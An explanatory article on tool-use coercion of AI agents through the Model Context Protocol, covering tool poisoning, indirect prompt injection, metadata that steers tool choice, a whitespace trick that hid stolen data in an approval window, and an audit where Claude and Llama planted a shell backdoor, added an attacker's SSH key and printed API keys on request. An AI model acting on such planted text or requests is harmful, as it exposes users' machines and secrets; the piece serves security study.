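# Tool-use coercion in language models: how a model is led to call privileged tools

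## Tool calls, the Model Context Protocol and its default servers

A language model by itself produces only text. To make it useful for office work or programming, developers connect it to tools, which are functions in other software that read a file, query a database or send a message. The model uses a tool by emitting a tool call, a structured output that names a function and gives its arguments. The surrounding software then runs the function. An agent is a language model that makes tool calls and uses their results in a loop until a task is done. A tool is privileged if it can change files, read secrets such as passwords, send data out or run code. Tool-use coercion is leading a model to call a privileged tool against the interests of the person it works for.

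The usual setting for tool-use coercion is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it on 25 November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic, 2024) explains that every new data source had until then needed its own custom connection. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the protocol's security, calls this the M × N problem, because connecting M model providers to N data sources can take up to M × N connectors. With a common protocol, each provider and each source implements the standard once, so only M + N implementations are needed.

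The standard spread quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders*, by two of its lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), reports more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so downloads far outnumber users. Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), from the Agentic AI Foundation, reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, though this ratio doesn't show the absolute volume. The foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has housed the protocol since December 2025. On 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* counted 78,140 published servers, the programs that supply the tools, and could measure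 installs for 24,806 of them. Ten servers accounted for about 65% of all measured installs, so the settings of a few popular servers matter more than the size of the catalogue suggests.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application that runs the model, connects it to servers and carries out its tool calls. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the assistants Claude and ChatGPT and the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor support the protocol. A client is a component inside the host that connects it to exactly one server, so a host with three servers runs three clients. Willison (2025) instead calls the whole application the client in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*.

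An MCP server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates to a host. As Willison points out, people install and run most MCP servers on their own computers. Others are remote services that the host reaches over the internet.

The Model Context Protocol specification divides what a server offers into tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions the model can execute. Resources are data for the user or the model to draw on, such as a log file. Prompts are message templates and workflows for users; Gaire and colleagues give the example of a template that collects a programmer's latest code changes for the model to describe. Tools matter most for coercion because the specification lets the model discover and call them based on what is in its context.

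Servers have recently gained another way to supply text. In *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (24 November 2026), Anthropic opened a public test of skills, which are written guidance, such as a step-by-step workflow, that a server's developer publishes alongside the tools. Claude loads a skill only when a task needs it. Skills update with the server, so users install nothing separately.

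### Saving a note, step by step

Suppose a user connects a desktop assistant to the Filesystem server, which reads and writes files, and asks the assistant to save a short note about a meeting.

Before the model runs, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its catalogue of tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name and a parameter schema, which lists the tool's inputs and their form. An entry normally also has a description in ordinary language, and it may include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The tool metadata consists of the names, descriptions and parameter schemas, along with the server's name. The relevant entry for the note is `write_file`, which takes a path and the text to write.

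The host then assembles the context, the text from which the model computes its next output. The context contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the application's developer), the tool metadata and the user's request. The model then produces a tool call that names `write_file` and supplies a path and the text of the note. This call is only structured text, and nothing on the disk changes unless the host parses it and decides to act on it.

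If the host goes ahead, its client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the name and arguments. The server writes the file and returns a result, typically a line of text with a flag for errors. The host adds the result to the context and runs the model again, and this time the model generates a reply telling the user that the note was saved.

One request often takes several rounds of tool calls. In *MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025), Claude called `list_allowed_directories`, `search_files`, `read_file` and `edit_file` in turn to add a single line to an existing file. Each result helped determine the next call, so a server's text can steer an agent as well as inform it. Error messages can do this too. If the path is wrong, the server returns a written explanation, and the specification advises hosts to pass it to the model so that the model can correct its arguments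 and try again.

*The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes a July 2026 revision of the protocol, in which the maintainers removed the opening handshake that older accounts describe. Every request now carries the details needed to process it, and a tool list includes a limit on how long the host may keep it before fetching a new one. These changes make little difference to coercion, because the tool metadata still ends up in the context and a server's developer can still change it after installation.

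### Approval prompts

The host can pause after the model outputs a tool call and show the call to the user before the server runs it. For the note, this approval prompt would display the tool's name, the path and the text, with buttons to allow or refuse the call.

The Model Context Protocol recommends these prompts but does not require them. Under its rules, a person "should" always be able to deny a call, and hosts "should" show the inputs before sending them, but developers may choose the interface. In technical standards, "should" marks advice that a developer may set aside for good reason, and Willison urged developers to read it here as "must". Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the primary defence against the risks of agents, and often the only one.

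An approval prompt protects users only to the extent that they can see and judge the call. Willison reports a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a long run of blank space pushed stolen data past the edge of Cursor's approval window. The editor hid the horizontal scroll bar, so the user saw only a two-letter greeting. Even when the prompt shows the full call, it works best for one like the saved note, whose effect is clear from its arguments, and is least effective when an agent makes dozens of calls in a row and the user starts to approve them out of habit.

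A server can also request confirmation. Since the July revision, it can respond to a call with a question, which the host shows to the user before repeating the call with the answer attached. 凤凰网's *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives two examples. The database service Supabase can require confirmation before a destructive command, and the code-hosting service GitHub can make the user type a repository's name before an agent deletes it. Such a check may stop a misled model's call even if the host runs calls without asking the user, provided the host passes the server's question to a person. It does not protect against a malicious server, whose developer would leave the question out.

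### One stream of text

The text in a model's context comes from people with very different authority to instruct it. The host's developer wrote the system prompt, and the user typed the request. The tool descriptions came from a server's developer, who may have no connection to either of them, and a tool result may contain text from anyone. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Hosts insert markers to show, for example, where the user's turn begins, and developers train models to give some sources more weight. But the model's tendency to follow those markers is learned, and no mechanism prevents a sentence in a file from having the same effect as a sentence from the user.

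A program can send a database a command and the text a visitor typed into a form separately, so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command. The language models in general use have no separate input of this kind. Gaire and colleagues write that many MCP systems keep context, metadata and instructions together without strong isolation. In April 2025, Willison wrote that models will trust anything that can send them "convincing sounding tokens". Training can reduce how often this happens, but the models still receive instructions and data in a single stream.

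Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, each server receives only the information it needs, and no server can see into another. This isolation protects the user's privacy from a server built to collect extra data, but it does much less against coercion, because the host combines the output of all the servers in one context. Text from a document store can therefore change the arguments of a call to a messaging service, even though the two servers never exchange data directly.

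The specification tells hosts to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host can follow that rule by ignoring the annotations, but it cannot ignore the tool's description, because the model relies on it to identify what the tool is for.

### The servers in the early experiments

A default server is a ready-made MCP server, run with its usual settings, that comes from the protocol's official collection or with a host. Radosevich and Halloran's audit, an early demonstration of coercion through such servers, used Filesystem, Slack, Everything and Chroma. The first three came with Anthropic's Claude Desktop at the time. Puppeteer, the official collection's server for controlling a web browser, is included here because it can also run code. The list of its tools comes from a tutorial by Lilly Tech Systems.

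| Server | Purpose | Privileged tools | Upkeep in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Works with files in the folders that its configuration allows | `write_file`, `edit_file` and `move_file` change files; `read_file` and `read_multiple_files` can read secrets | Current reference server |
| Slack | Reads and posts messages in the workplace chat service Slack | `slack_post_message` and `slack_reply_to_thread` send data out | Original archived; the company Zencoder has taken it over |
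| Everything | Lets developers test the clients they build | `printEnv` reads environment variables | Current reference server |
| Chroma | Stores documents and finds them again by query | `add_documents`, `modify_collection` and `delete_collection` change stored data | Comes from Chroma's own repository |
| Puppeteer | Controls a web browser | `evaluate` runs JavaScript in a page; `fill` and `click` can send data out through a form | Archived |

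`printEnv` looks the most harmless of these tools but is among the most sensitive, because it prints environment variables. These are settings that an operating system passes to a program, and developers often use them to store API keys, which act as passwords that give one program access to another. Chroma is a default server only in a loose sense, since it comes from outside the official collection. Its most important tool for coercion is `query_documents`, which is unprivileged but brings stored text into the model's context, regardless of who wrote it.

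By April 2026 the official collection had shrunk to seven servers, listed on the Model Context Protocol project's own page: Everything, Fetch, Filesystem, Git, Memory, Sequential Thinking and Time. The project described them as teaching examples and warned that they were not ready for production use. Brethof AI's *awesome-mcp-servers*, an independent list whose compilers checked its links on 13 October 2026, also has seven. The maintainers promise no further bug fixes or security updates for the archived servers, which include Slack and Puppeteer, according to a notice reproduced by Glama, a directory of MCP servers. Findings from 2025 about Filesystem therefore concern a server that is still current, while those about the original Slack server concern code that its first maintainers have abandoned. Any replacement Slack server that can post messages still gives a misled model the same power.

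### Three channels, and who controls them

Coercion can enter the loop through the request, through the content that the agent reads or through the tool metadata.

The user normally types the request and so controls it. A user who knowingly directs an agent against someone else is misusing it, which is a separate problem. Coercion requires either that someone else type the request or that the user pass on wording without understanding what it will do. Radosevich and Halloran accept that the need for direct access keeps this threat low in general, but consider it much higher in shared offices.

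Many people with no access to a user's computer can still write content that the user's agent reads, such as an incoming message, a web page or a document in a shared folder. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in such content for an agent to read while it does someone else's task. Willison gives the example of a server that connects a model to a WhatsApp account. Anyone who can message the user can then give text to a model that is able to forward the user's other messages.

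The server's developer controls the tool metadata, as does anyone who tampers with an installer or an update. Putting instructions in this metadata is called tool poisoning. The model reads these instructions before it calls any tool, but many users never see the tool descriptions. Skills belong to the same channel because the same developer writes them. Tool results are a mixed case because the developer controls how the server packages them, but an outsider may have written the content.

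Coercion differs from an ordinary bug. Willison describes a notification tool that inserted a message's text, unchecked, into an operating system command, so a specially written message could make the computer run other commands. That is a programming error with a well-known fix. In coercion, each part can work as its developer intended. For example, `write_file` writes the file that the call names, and `slack_post_message` posts the text it receives. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Coercion also requires an adversary, so a model that deletes the wrong file because it got an argument wrong has not been coerced. One incident can still involve both coercion and a bug, as when a misled model writes the message that triggers the bug in the notification tool.

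## How a model chooses which tool to call

Tool-use coercion works only if the model writes the name of a privileged tool into a tool call. The model generates that name like any other text, one token at a time, by computing a probability for each possible next token. Anything in the context that raises the probability of one tool's name relative to another's, or relative to a reply without a call, can therefore change what the agent does.

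### Learning to write tool calls

Developers teach models to use tools after the initial training on text, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce recorded conversations in which a request leads to tool calls, results and an answer. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. *MUA-RL* (2025), which covers agents that talk with a user over several turns, describes the first stage as a light "cold start" before the second. *EnvFactory* (2026) follows the same order and removes failed tool calls from the recorded examples.

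According to *BehaviorPilot* (2026), training examples come from real tools, from language models that make up the tools' replies, or from synthetic environments. Real services charge fees and limit requests, while simulated replies may not match the real tool's. Some developers combine sources. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), on a small model of that name, describes a mix of live MCP services, local Python tools and simulated tools. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) puts its simulated training data at 161,608 samples, or about 1.3 billion tokens. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 73,883 artificial tools and found that training on them also improved models' use of real ones.

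*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes such a simulation. Live MCP servers were too unstable and had rate limits, so the developers had a language model read each tool's documentation and schema, check a call's arguments against the schema, and write a realistic result. The simulated tools therefore behave as documented, and a model trained on this data gets a lot of practice matching requests to metadata but hardly any questioning the metadata. This may help explain why models take tool descriptions at face value, though that is conjecture.

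OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains that the company inserts a developer's tool definitions into the system message in a syntax it has trained the model on. An optional strict mode makes the arguments of a call fit the tool's schema, but it doesn't check whether the model should have made the call.

### Whether to call any tool

By default, according to OpenAI's guide, the model chooses when to call tools and how many to call. A developer can instead require a call, specify which function to call, or prohibit calls. OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes training these models to use tools within those steps, which OpenAI says improves their decisions about when and how to call tools.

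Models' decisions about whether to call a tool are still far from optimal. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the same tasks without a tool, with a compulsory tool and with a free choice. They defined need as a failure to reach an acceptable answer unaided, and utility as the score with the tool minus the score without it. One task asked for descriptions of 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. Given the choice, it searched in 32% of cases and again scored 0.85. Searching only where it improved the score would have given 0.94, with searches in 39% of cases, so GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have but in the wrong cases. Given the same choice, Llama 3.2 3B searched every time and Mistral 3.1 24B never did.

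Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that six open models tended to overuse tools. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models could solve without tools. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" barely changed their behaviour. They made fewer calls when told that tools were expensive, but for Qwen3-4B, each call saved on a hard task lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as one saved on an easy task.

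The tools in both studies, such as web search and calculators, were harmless. But if a model calls tools because they are available, an attacker only has to make a malicious tool look roughly relevant for the model to call it.

### Metadata in place of code

The model's context contains a tool's metadata but not its code, so the model cannot inspect the tool before calling it. The server's developer can change either the code or the metadata without changing the other. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the description "entirely decoupled" from what the tool does. The model gets evidence of the tool's behaviour only after the code has run, from a result that the server also writes.

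In large collections, a tool's metadata can affect both whether the tool is shortlisted and whether the model chooses it. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which software first retrieves a shortlist of tools whose metadata resembles the request, and the model then picks from the shortlist. OpenAI offers a version of this for GPT-5.4 and later models, which can search for tools and load them into the context when needed.

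### Changing one field at a time

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) compared how much the server name, tool name, description and parameter schema influence a model's choice of tool. They began with the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools from five public registries, where tools for the same job often share a name but take different inputs. Among 288 tools for sending email, 169 were named `send_email`, but they used 78 different sets of parameters. Only 14.8% of the 169 tools used the most common set.

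Real tools with different schemas usually differ in other ways too, so the registries alone cannot show which difference affects a model's choice. The researchers therefore built their own variants for five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, creating a GitHub issue (a problem report) and creating a GitHub pull request (a proposal to merge code changes). For each task, they used 50 requests and offered two, three or five tools that could all do the job. The tools differed only in one field and in a random two-letter suffix that distinguished them. Names and schemas took either a form common in the registries or a rarer one. Descriptions either briefly stated the tool's function or gave a fuller account that also explained the parameters.

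The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, with extended reasoning off or at its minimum. Li and colleagues rotated the list so that each tool appeared equally often in each position, and recorded which tool the model called without running it. They then analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choice among listed options:

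Pr(Y = i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Pr(Y = i) is the probability that the model calls the tool in position i. xᵢ is 1 if that tool has the common or fuller form of the field and 0 if it has the other form. The coefficient β measures the effect of that form, and γᵢ measures the effect of being in position i instead of last, so γ is zero for the last position. The sum in the denominator runs over all the tools on offer, so the probabilities add up to 1. The three fields that stay the same contribute equally to every tool and cancel out. For each combination of field, model, task and number of tools, the researchers found the values of β and the γ terms that together made the observed choices most probable.

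Suppose GPT-5.4 mini has to send an email and sees three tools, one of which has the favoured form of a field. The schema coefficient for this case is 4.13. If every γ is set to zero to exclude the effect of position, the favoured tool has a weight of exp(4.13), or about 62, and each of the others has a weight of exp(0), or 1. The favoured tool's share is then 62 / (62 + 1 + 1), or about 97%. If one tool has the favoured name instead, the coefficient is 1.98 and the weight is about 7.2, which gives that tool a share of 78%. A random choice would give each tool 33%.

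| Field | Favoured form | Other form | β | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` | 4.13 | 97% |
| Server name | `email-server` | `message-server` | 2.39 | 85% |
| Tool name | `send_email` | `send_gmail` | 1.98 | 78% |
| Description | Explains the parameters and the result | One short sentence | 1.37 | 66% |

These coefficients combine trials in which one of the three tools had the favoured form with trials in which two did. The schema coefficient is similar in both cases (4.04 with one tool and 4.50 with two). A fuller description, however, helps a tool most when the other two have poorer ones. Its coefficient is 2.17 when only one tool has the fuller text and 0.35, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when two have it.

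Schemas also had the strongest effect across the other models and tasks. The researchers tested 30 combinations of model and task, counting two phrasings of the pull-request task separately. In 19 of them, the schema had the largest statistically significant coefficient. Models generally preferred separate inputs to a single bundled one, and when creating an issue they chose a tool with separate inputs in 93% to 100% of trials. There were exceptions, and DeepSeek, for instance, showed no clear preference when placing an order. Fuller descriptions had a clear effect in 21 of the 30 combinations, always in the tool's favour, while tool names had one in only 6 of 29 usable estimates.

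Li and colleagues also tested the email task with two tools that differed in all four fields at once. The schema again had the largest coefficient for four of the five models, while the description had the largest for Qwen.

### The recipient field

A tool's schema specifies how to fill in a call, but it can also affect which tool the model chooses. Li and colleagues tested pairs of email tools that were identical except for one parameter name. When they renamed `to` as `recipient_id` in one tool, the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they renamed it `receiver` instead, the models chose that tool 35% to 51% of the time.

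The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the models were not simply matching words. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an internal identifier, whereas the user has supplied an email address. Another comparison supports this explanation. When the researchers gave the corresponding fields of both tools the same description, the models chose the tool with `to` between 50% and 60% of the time, down from between 90% and 99%, so the field's name had little effect once the description made its purpose clear.

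The wording of the request can also change the preference. For pull requests, all five models preferred the tool with separate fields for a repository's owner and name when the user gave the two separately. When the user gave them as one path, this preference weakened in every model, and Qwen switched to preferring the tool with a single field. The models seem to use the schema to judge whether a tool suits the request, although the experiment measured only their choices, not how they made them.

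An attacker can therefore get a malicious tool called without using any suspicious wording. Much of the effect would come from inputs that closely match what users usually type, and a reviewer who read only the descriptions would find nothing wrong.

### Position in the list

When tools are otherwise similar, models tend to choose the first. In the order task with two tools that differed only in a server or tool name, all five models chose the first in 92% to 100% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so every time, even when the descriptions differed. A strong preference for one schema could outweigh position. GPT-5.4 mini chose the tool with separate inputs in 97% of trials and the first tool in only 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

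Faghih and colleagues had already found this bias in older models. They offered two copies of a tool with the same description, and GPT-4.1 made correct calls to the first in 80.2% of cases and to the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never made a correct call to the second. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that a host can counter the effect by shuffling the list for each request. Shuffling does not address preferences for particular wording.

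An explicit requirement in the request can completely override the effect of tool order. Li and colleagues gave five models two email tools, only one of which had an optional field for copying in a second recipient (`cc`). When the request did not mention a copy, the models chose the tool with the extra field in 45% to 63% of trials and mostly picked whichever tool came first. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose the tool with the field in every valid trial, even when it came second.

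The misleading field name weakened even this result. When the field was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, Gemini and Qwen still always chose the tool that could send the copy. GPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials and otherwise called a tool that could not do what the user had asked.

### Descriptions that advertise

Explaining a parameter is a legitimate way to improve a tool's description, but Faghih and colleagues tested the effect of simply promoting the tool. They took requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of whether models call functions correctly, and offered each model two copies of the tool it needed, one with the original description and one with an edited description. They ran each pair in both orders and counted how often the model called each copy with correct arguments.

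The edited copy had one added sentence, which called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged the model to call it whenever possible. The models used this copy more than seven times as often as the original. GPT-4.1 called the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, and the figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 66.9% and 8.5%. Combining this sentence with other edits, including claims of popularity and a usage example, raised the ratio to about 12 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 11 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of requests that the models handled correctly hardly changed, so a user who looked only at the outcome would have had no reason to notice that the models were using a different tool.

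The effect of a tool's wording varied by model. Claiming that a tool was "actively maintained" made GPT-4.1 use it more than four times as often as the original, but Qwen2.5-7B less than twice as often. Mentioning a well-known company or person increased use by GPT-4.1 and made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B. When Faghih and colleagues extended the comparison to ten models, the assertive sentence worked on all of them. The most sensitive was o4-mini, a reasoning model, which on average used tools with that sentence 17 times as often as the competing versions. Reasoning before a call therefore does not by itself protect against such wording, and Faghih and colleagues raise the possibility that it strengthens the bias. Li and colleagues' results cannot show whether it does, because they kept reasoning to a minimum.

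### Bias without an advertiser

Even when nobody has edited the metadata to win calls, models favour some tools over equivalent ones. Blankenstein and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real services that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, so that each service came first once. To measure bias they used the total variation distance from an even split:

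δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Pᵢ is the share of choices that goes to service i, and K is the number of services. An even split scores 0, and a model that always picks the same one of five services scores 0.8. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.33, so a third of its choices would have to move to other services to make the split even. The researchers also calculated this measure for positions in the list, and the average of the two scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 across the seven models. Several models from different companies favoured the same services, so an edit that leads one model to call a service more often may well have the same effect on others.

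The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. But a regression on this and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from preferences learned in training, which checking the context alone would not reveal. Further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens full of one service's metadata raised the model's use of that service from 0.6% to 12.8%.

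When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled parts of the metadata, changing the parameters alone had the least effect and changing the descriptions had a much larger one. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the two experiments altered different things. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the written explanations of the parameters with random text for all the services in a group, and the models could still use the services' different descriptions to choose between them. Li and colleagues changed the names and structure of the parameters in some of the tools and kept the descriptions identical. Schemas may therefore matter most when descriptions leave the choice open, as they often do among the many email tools with the same name and a one-line description.

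As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model list every service that could handle the request, then picked one at random. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable service and found 89% of the suitable ones. This method makes competition among honest providers fairer but protects less against a malicious one. The smaller model also relies on metadata, so a malicious tool with a plausible description would still get an equal share of the calls.

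None of these experiments used a tool to harm anyone. The studies used single requests, and every tool on offer could do the job except when the user asked for a copy of an email. In that case, a misleading field name led some models to choose a tool that could not send the copy, so they only partly fulfilled the request. The studies show that whoever writes a tool's metadata can steer calls towards that tool. That alone can expose data, because a server that receives a call to send an email also receives the email. But the studies do not show that a model will call a tool for which the request gives no reason, or act against the user because a description contains malicious instructions.

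### The choice inside the model

Researchers can detect part of the choice before the model writes anything. At each layer of its network, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt for two or three requests that called for the same tool, and averaged them into a "tool vector". To steer the model from tool a to tool b, they subtracted the first tool's vector from the second's and added a scaled copy of the difference to the hidden state for a new request:

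h ← h + α(v_b − v_a)

Here h is the hidden state, v_a and v_b are the two tool vectors, and α sets the strength of the push. In tests on eight open models with a list of 15 artificial tools, the push switched the call to the chosen target in 56% to 78% of the 210 possible pairs, depending on the model. Without the push, the models named the target in at most 1% of cases, and random vectors of the same length switched no more than three pairs.

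At the network's last layer, the push may do no more than raise the score of the first token in the target tool's name. There it could not, for example, switch a call from `get_weather` to `get_news`, because both names begin with the same token. In the middle layers of the three models that the researchers examined closely, the push worked better than a vector designed only to raise the name's score. It also kept nearly all its effect after they removed the part that favoured the name. The model therefore makes some of the choice before it starts to select words.

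The method is weaker on real services, reaching the exact target in only about a third of trials on one widely used collection. The researchers did not test it inside a running agent, and the models were small, with 4 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an attacker who can only supply text does not have. The experiments therefore help explain how tool choice works but do not add another channel for coercion.

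The hidden state also reflects the decision to call any tool at all. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the hidden state whether a model would fail a task without a tool. It scored between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was well above the score for the models' own answers when asked to reason about whether they needed a tool. The researchers then used the classifier to write the opening sentence of the model's reply, announcing either a direct answer or a tool call. This reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

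Wu, Lee and colleagues likewise used hidden states to predict whether a model needed a tool, and for most models these predictions were more accurate than the model's own judgments. They were much less successful at predicting whether a call would help, even when they added the tool's description. Need depends on the model and the task, whereas the benefit of a call also depends on what the tool will return, which is not available when the model chooses.

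## Harmful requests in ordinary wording, and training models to refuse them

A model can refuse a request even when it has the right tool for it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) notes that this training is overwhelmingly about text, where the harm is in what the model writes. When a model uses tools, the harm is in the action, and people can phrase a request for a harmful action as routine office work. A falsely benign request is a harmful request in ordinary wording, without the terms that usually trigger a refusal.

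In their April 2025 audit, Radosevich and Halloran typed harmful requests in ordinary wording directly to agents connected to the Filesystem server. They looked for three harms. In malicious code execution, an attacker inserts harmful code into the user's system files. In remote access, the attacker gains immediate access to the user's computer. In credential theft, the attacker covertly extracts secrets, such as API keys, from files or environment variables. The first two overlap here because the inserted code gave the attacker access to the computer whenever the user opened a new terminal, the window for typing commands.

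### Requests to Claude and Llama

The researchers asked Claude 3.7 to plant a backdoor by adding a command to a file that the computer runs at the start of each terminal session. When they encoded the command as numbers, Claude decoded it, explained that it would allow anyone who connected to control the computer, and refused. When they wrote the command in plain text, Claude gave a milder warning but added the command.

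Claude also refused a similar command in plain text, so the disguise may not have caused the first refusal. It still refused after the user claimed to be a developer who would otherwise anger a boss and lose a million dollars. The plain-text command would have connected only to the computer it ran on, so it was arguably less dangerous than the one Claude had added.

For remote access, the request was to add the attacker's SSH key to the computer's list of accepted keys. An SSH key is a cryptographic credential that lets its holder log in without a password. Claude refused one such request and carried out another without mentioning security. It also carried out a third, which was brusquely worded, and warned only after adding the key that such keys should come from trusted sources.

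Llama-3.3-70B carried out requests for all three harms. For credential theft, it listed the available folders and files and then printed two API keys from one of the files. Llama refused only when the researchers added a phrase with an openly harmful term, such as "hack", "steal" or "break into". Radosevich and Halloran conclude that Llama's refusals required explicit harmful language. But each added phrase also made the user's harmful intent explicit, and a careful human assistant would refuse for that reason too. The comparison doesn't show whether Llama reacted to the word or to the stated purpose. For security, it matters more that Llama planted the backdoor when nobody stated a purpose, even though the effect was clear from the command itself.

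Each of these results is a single demonstration, so the audit proves that both models could carry out such requests, but not how often they would. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one run and a tool call on the next. A separate filter in Anthropic's service may also have contributed to Claude's refusals, and the researchers use "guardrails" to mean the whole system.

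### If the attacker can already type

One objection is that anyone who can type a request to a desktop assistant is already at the user's computer and could edit the file by hand, with no risk of a refusal. Radosevich and Halloran's reply about shared offices only partly answers this, because a colleague who can reach the keyboard can usually open the file too. The reply is stronger where people share an assistant but not the account it runs under. For example, a team's chat assistant may run on a server with its own files and keys, and someone who is allowed to chat with it but not to log in to the server could gain access to them through the model.

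The attacker does not have to be the user. The user may paste in the attacker's wording, or the agent may read it in a document, as in the audit's document-based attacks. A model could stop such an attack by recognising either that the document has no authority to give instructions or that the action is harmful. Direct requests test only whether the model recognises the harm. A model that plants a backdoor for its user might still ignore the same instruction on a web page, so these experiments do not predict how often planted instructions succeed. They do suggest that a model has little further protection once it mistakes a document's text for the user's wishes.

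### Refusals that depend on wording

Larger experiments with chat models support the idea that refusals depend heavily on wording. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) rewrote requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, removing words and phrases with openly negative associations but keeping the aim and relevant details. Across ten models, AdvBench's original requests succeeded 3.86% of the time on average, and the rewritten ones 87.54%. For HarmBench, the rewriting raised the average success rate from 10.55% to 79.10%. Some rewritten requests also had a new, invented setting, so vocabulary was not the only change.

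The test collections may have hidden the problem. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to others in the set, so a model can score well by recognising a few phrases. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, attribute the weakness to shallow training, which leads models to reject harmful prompts without much reasoning.

Giving a model tools weakens its refusals further. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. In ordinary conversation, Qwen3-8B refused 97.1% of the harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1%. Describing the model as an agent did not lower these rates. The models refused less often when they could see the relevant tools, and even less often when they had to act through them.

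In *Behavior Beyond Text*, models refused 44% to 76% of harmful requests in chat but often failed to refuse similar requests that called for a tool. The researchers restored the models' internal refusal signal, a pattern in the hidden state, to its level without tools. In most models, this prevented only a minority of unsafe calls, so a weaker refusal signal explains only part of the difference. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which studies models that also process images, suggests that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results fill the context. Repeating the request just before the final answer partly restored refusals.

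A model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still make the tool call in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls made by open models came with a genuine written refusal. If the host runs the call regardless of the text, the refusal doesn't prevent the harm.

### From vulnerability records to test requests

Training a model to refuse falsely benign requests requires many examples of them. In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) built a dataset of them called MCP-FBAs, short for "falsely benign attacks". Halloran started with the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, a public list of known security flaws, which held 291,161 records in April 2025. Filtering for malicious code execution, remote access, credential theft and attacks on Linux left 34,391 records.

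OpenAI's GPT-4o then translated each record into a sequence of Linux commands and judged whether an agent could achieve the same result with the Filesystem server's ten tools. It judged only 1,150 attacks feasible, about 3% of the filtered records. For each one, GPT-4o wrote the sequence of tool calls and a friendly request that would lead to it. Halloran kept 115 of the requests for testing and used the other 1,035 for training.

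The training data also contains 1,035 legitimate requests, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Claude wrote these in the roles of users such as a business executive, a student or an AI researcher, and Halloran checked them by hand. The harmful requests received only spot checks, including 100 random samples from the final set.

Some of the harmful requests are worded less innocently than the dataset's name suggests. One asks for a look at a server program's logs because they might contain hints about credentials. Another asks the agent to lend the user authenticated access for a moment. Neither uses a word like "steal", but both sound like an outsider asking for a favour, which gives a model more evidence of harmful intent than a plain instruction to add a key to a file.

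### Counting refusals over ten attempts

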